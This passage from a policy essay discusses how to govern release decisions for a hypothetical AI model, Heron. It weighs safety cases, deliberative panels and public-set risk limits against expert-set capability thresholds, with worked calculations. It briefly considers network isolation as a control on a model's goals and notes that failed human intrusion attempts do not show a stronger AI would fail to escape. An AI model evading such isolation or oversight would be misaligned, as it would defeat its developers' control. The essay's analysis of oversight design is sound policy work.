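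If the machines running the model really are disconnected from outside networks, the model's goals and how often it acts on them matter much less. A reviewer can also find out whether engineers ever plug in a laptop for maintenance. Isolation seems especially useful during training and testing, which a threshold that takes effect only at release doesn't cover.

The method works well here because the developer controls the building. A safety case for release would have to depend much more on what the model can do, because the developer doesn't control the people who will use Heron. The main evidence that Heron can't substantially help a beginner would be the same forty-volunteer trial, and putting it in a structured argument wouldn't narrow its confidence interval. Even the case for training has a similar weakness, because a month of failed attempts by human hackers doesn't prove that a stronger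 AI system would fail too.

A developer also writes its safety case to persuade, and reviewers may focus on the claims it makes and miss a danger it omits. If they find no fault, they still have to decide whether the system is *sufficiently* safe, and "sufficiently" is the kind of word that caused problems in the thresholds. A safety case can make the reasoning easier to inspect, but somebody else has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

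### How a panel can fail

Deliberation would address that question directly, but it has its own problems. The developer knows far more about its model than anyone else on the panel and can send its best people to every meeting. Whoever chooses the members also strongly influences the result. A panel selected by the industry could give a company's threshold unearned legitimacy, which might make it harder for the public to object.

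The panel may also fail to decide, so somebody has to choose before it meets whether the developer may release Heron or must wait in the meantime. Members who prefer that default can get their way by prolonging the discussion. The default therefore places the burden of proof on their opponents, just as a precautionary threshold places it on one side.

A panel may also be too slow. OpenAI decided Astra's rating in 25 days, so a panel that met for six months might deliver a careful judgement about a model the company had already replaced. The panel would do better to settle in advance how much danger people will tolerate, and leave the rating of individual models to a group that can work faster.

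### A public limit and an expert threshold

This suggests having the public set the tolerable level of risk and experts work out which capabilities would exceed it. Koessler and colleagues propose something similar, with regulators setting the limit. Dividing the work between the public and experts separates a question about values from a question about facts, and the public would have to meet only every few years.

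The experts surveyed were lukewarm about the statement that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds. Their ratings averaged 0.54 overall, 0.70 among those outside the private sector and −0.08 among those inside it. Several participants in the summit discussion also thought it difficult to translate a limit on risk into a limit on capability.

The earlier formula for Heron shows why. Suppose the public will tolerate one additional successful attack per thousand years, and that a fifth of the groups that attempt an attack would get Heron's help despite the safeguards. An expert who expects one attempt per decade can let Heron raise a group's chance of success by up to five percentage points:

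$$\frac{0.001}{0.1 \times 0.2} = 0.05$$

An expert who expects ten attempts a year can allow only a hundredth of that, or 0.05 percentage points. Both experts have followed the public's instruction. The developer might be able to test for a rise of 5 percentage points with a very large trial, but it has no realistic way to test for a rise of 0.05. In practice, whoever picks the expert would therefore have as much influence over the threshold as the public did.

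The public could reduce experts' influence by giving fuller instructions. It could require developers to use an estimate near the cautious end of the range when experts disagree, and it could choose the default for cases where no estimate is good enough. Experts would still supply the estimates, but the public would decide how much to allow for error in them.

Another option is to ask the public about capabilities directly, without estimating attacks. For example, nine panel members could hear the evidence and each name the largest rise in the share of beginners finishing the laboratory task that they would accept without filters. Suppose their answers, in percentage points, are 0, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 20 and 30. If each member prefers levels closer to their own answer, the middle answer of 10 beats every alternative in a majority vote. Arrow's problem doesn't arise because the members are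 choosing a point on a single scale. It could arise if they also had to choose who gets access to the model and how long the filters stay on.

The voting rule still affects the result. If six of the nine had to accept the level, the highest possible figure would be 5 points instead of 10. The developer would then need a trial with about 2,600 volunteers instead of about 660 to show that Heron was below that figure, and it might well decide that adding the filters was cheaper.

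Nine people can't represent everyone a pandemic would affect, and a national panel has no mandate from people in other countries. The panel would also need legal force, because developers could otherwise ignore answers they disliked. For now, even signatories of the European code write their own criteria for acceptable risk. A legislature could change that without waiting for better estimates of how many attacks to expect, because it would only be deciding who sets the acceptable level of risk.
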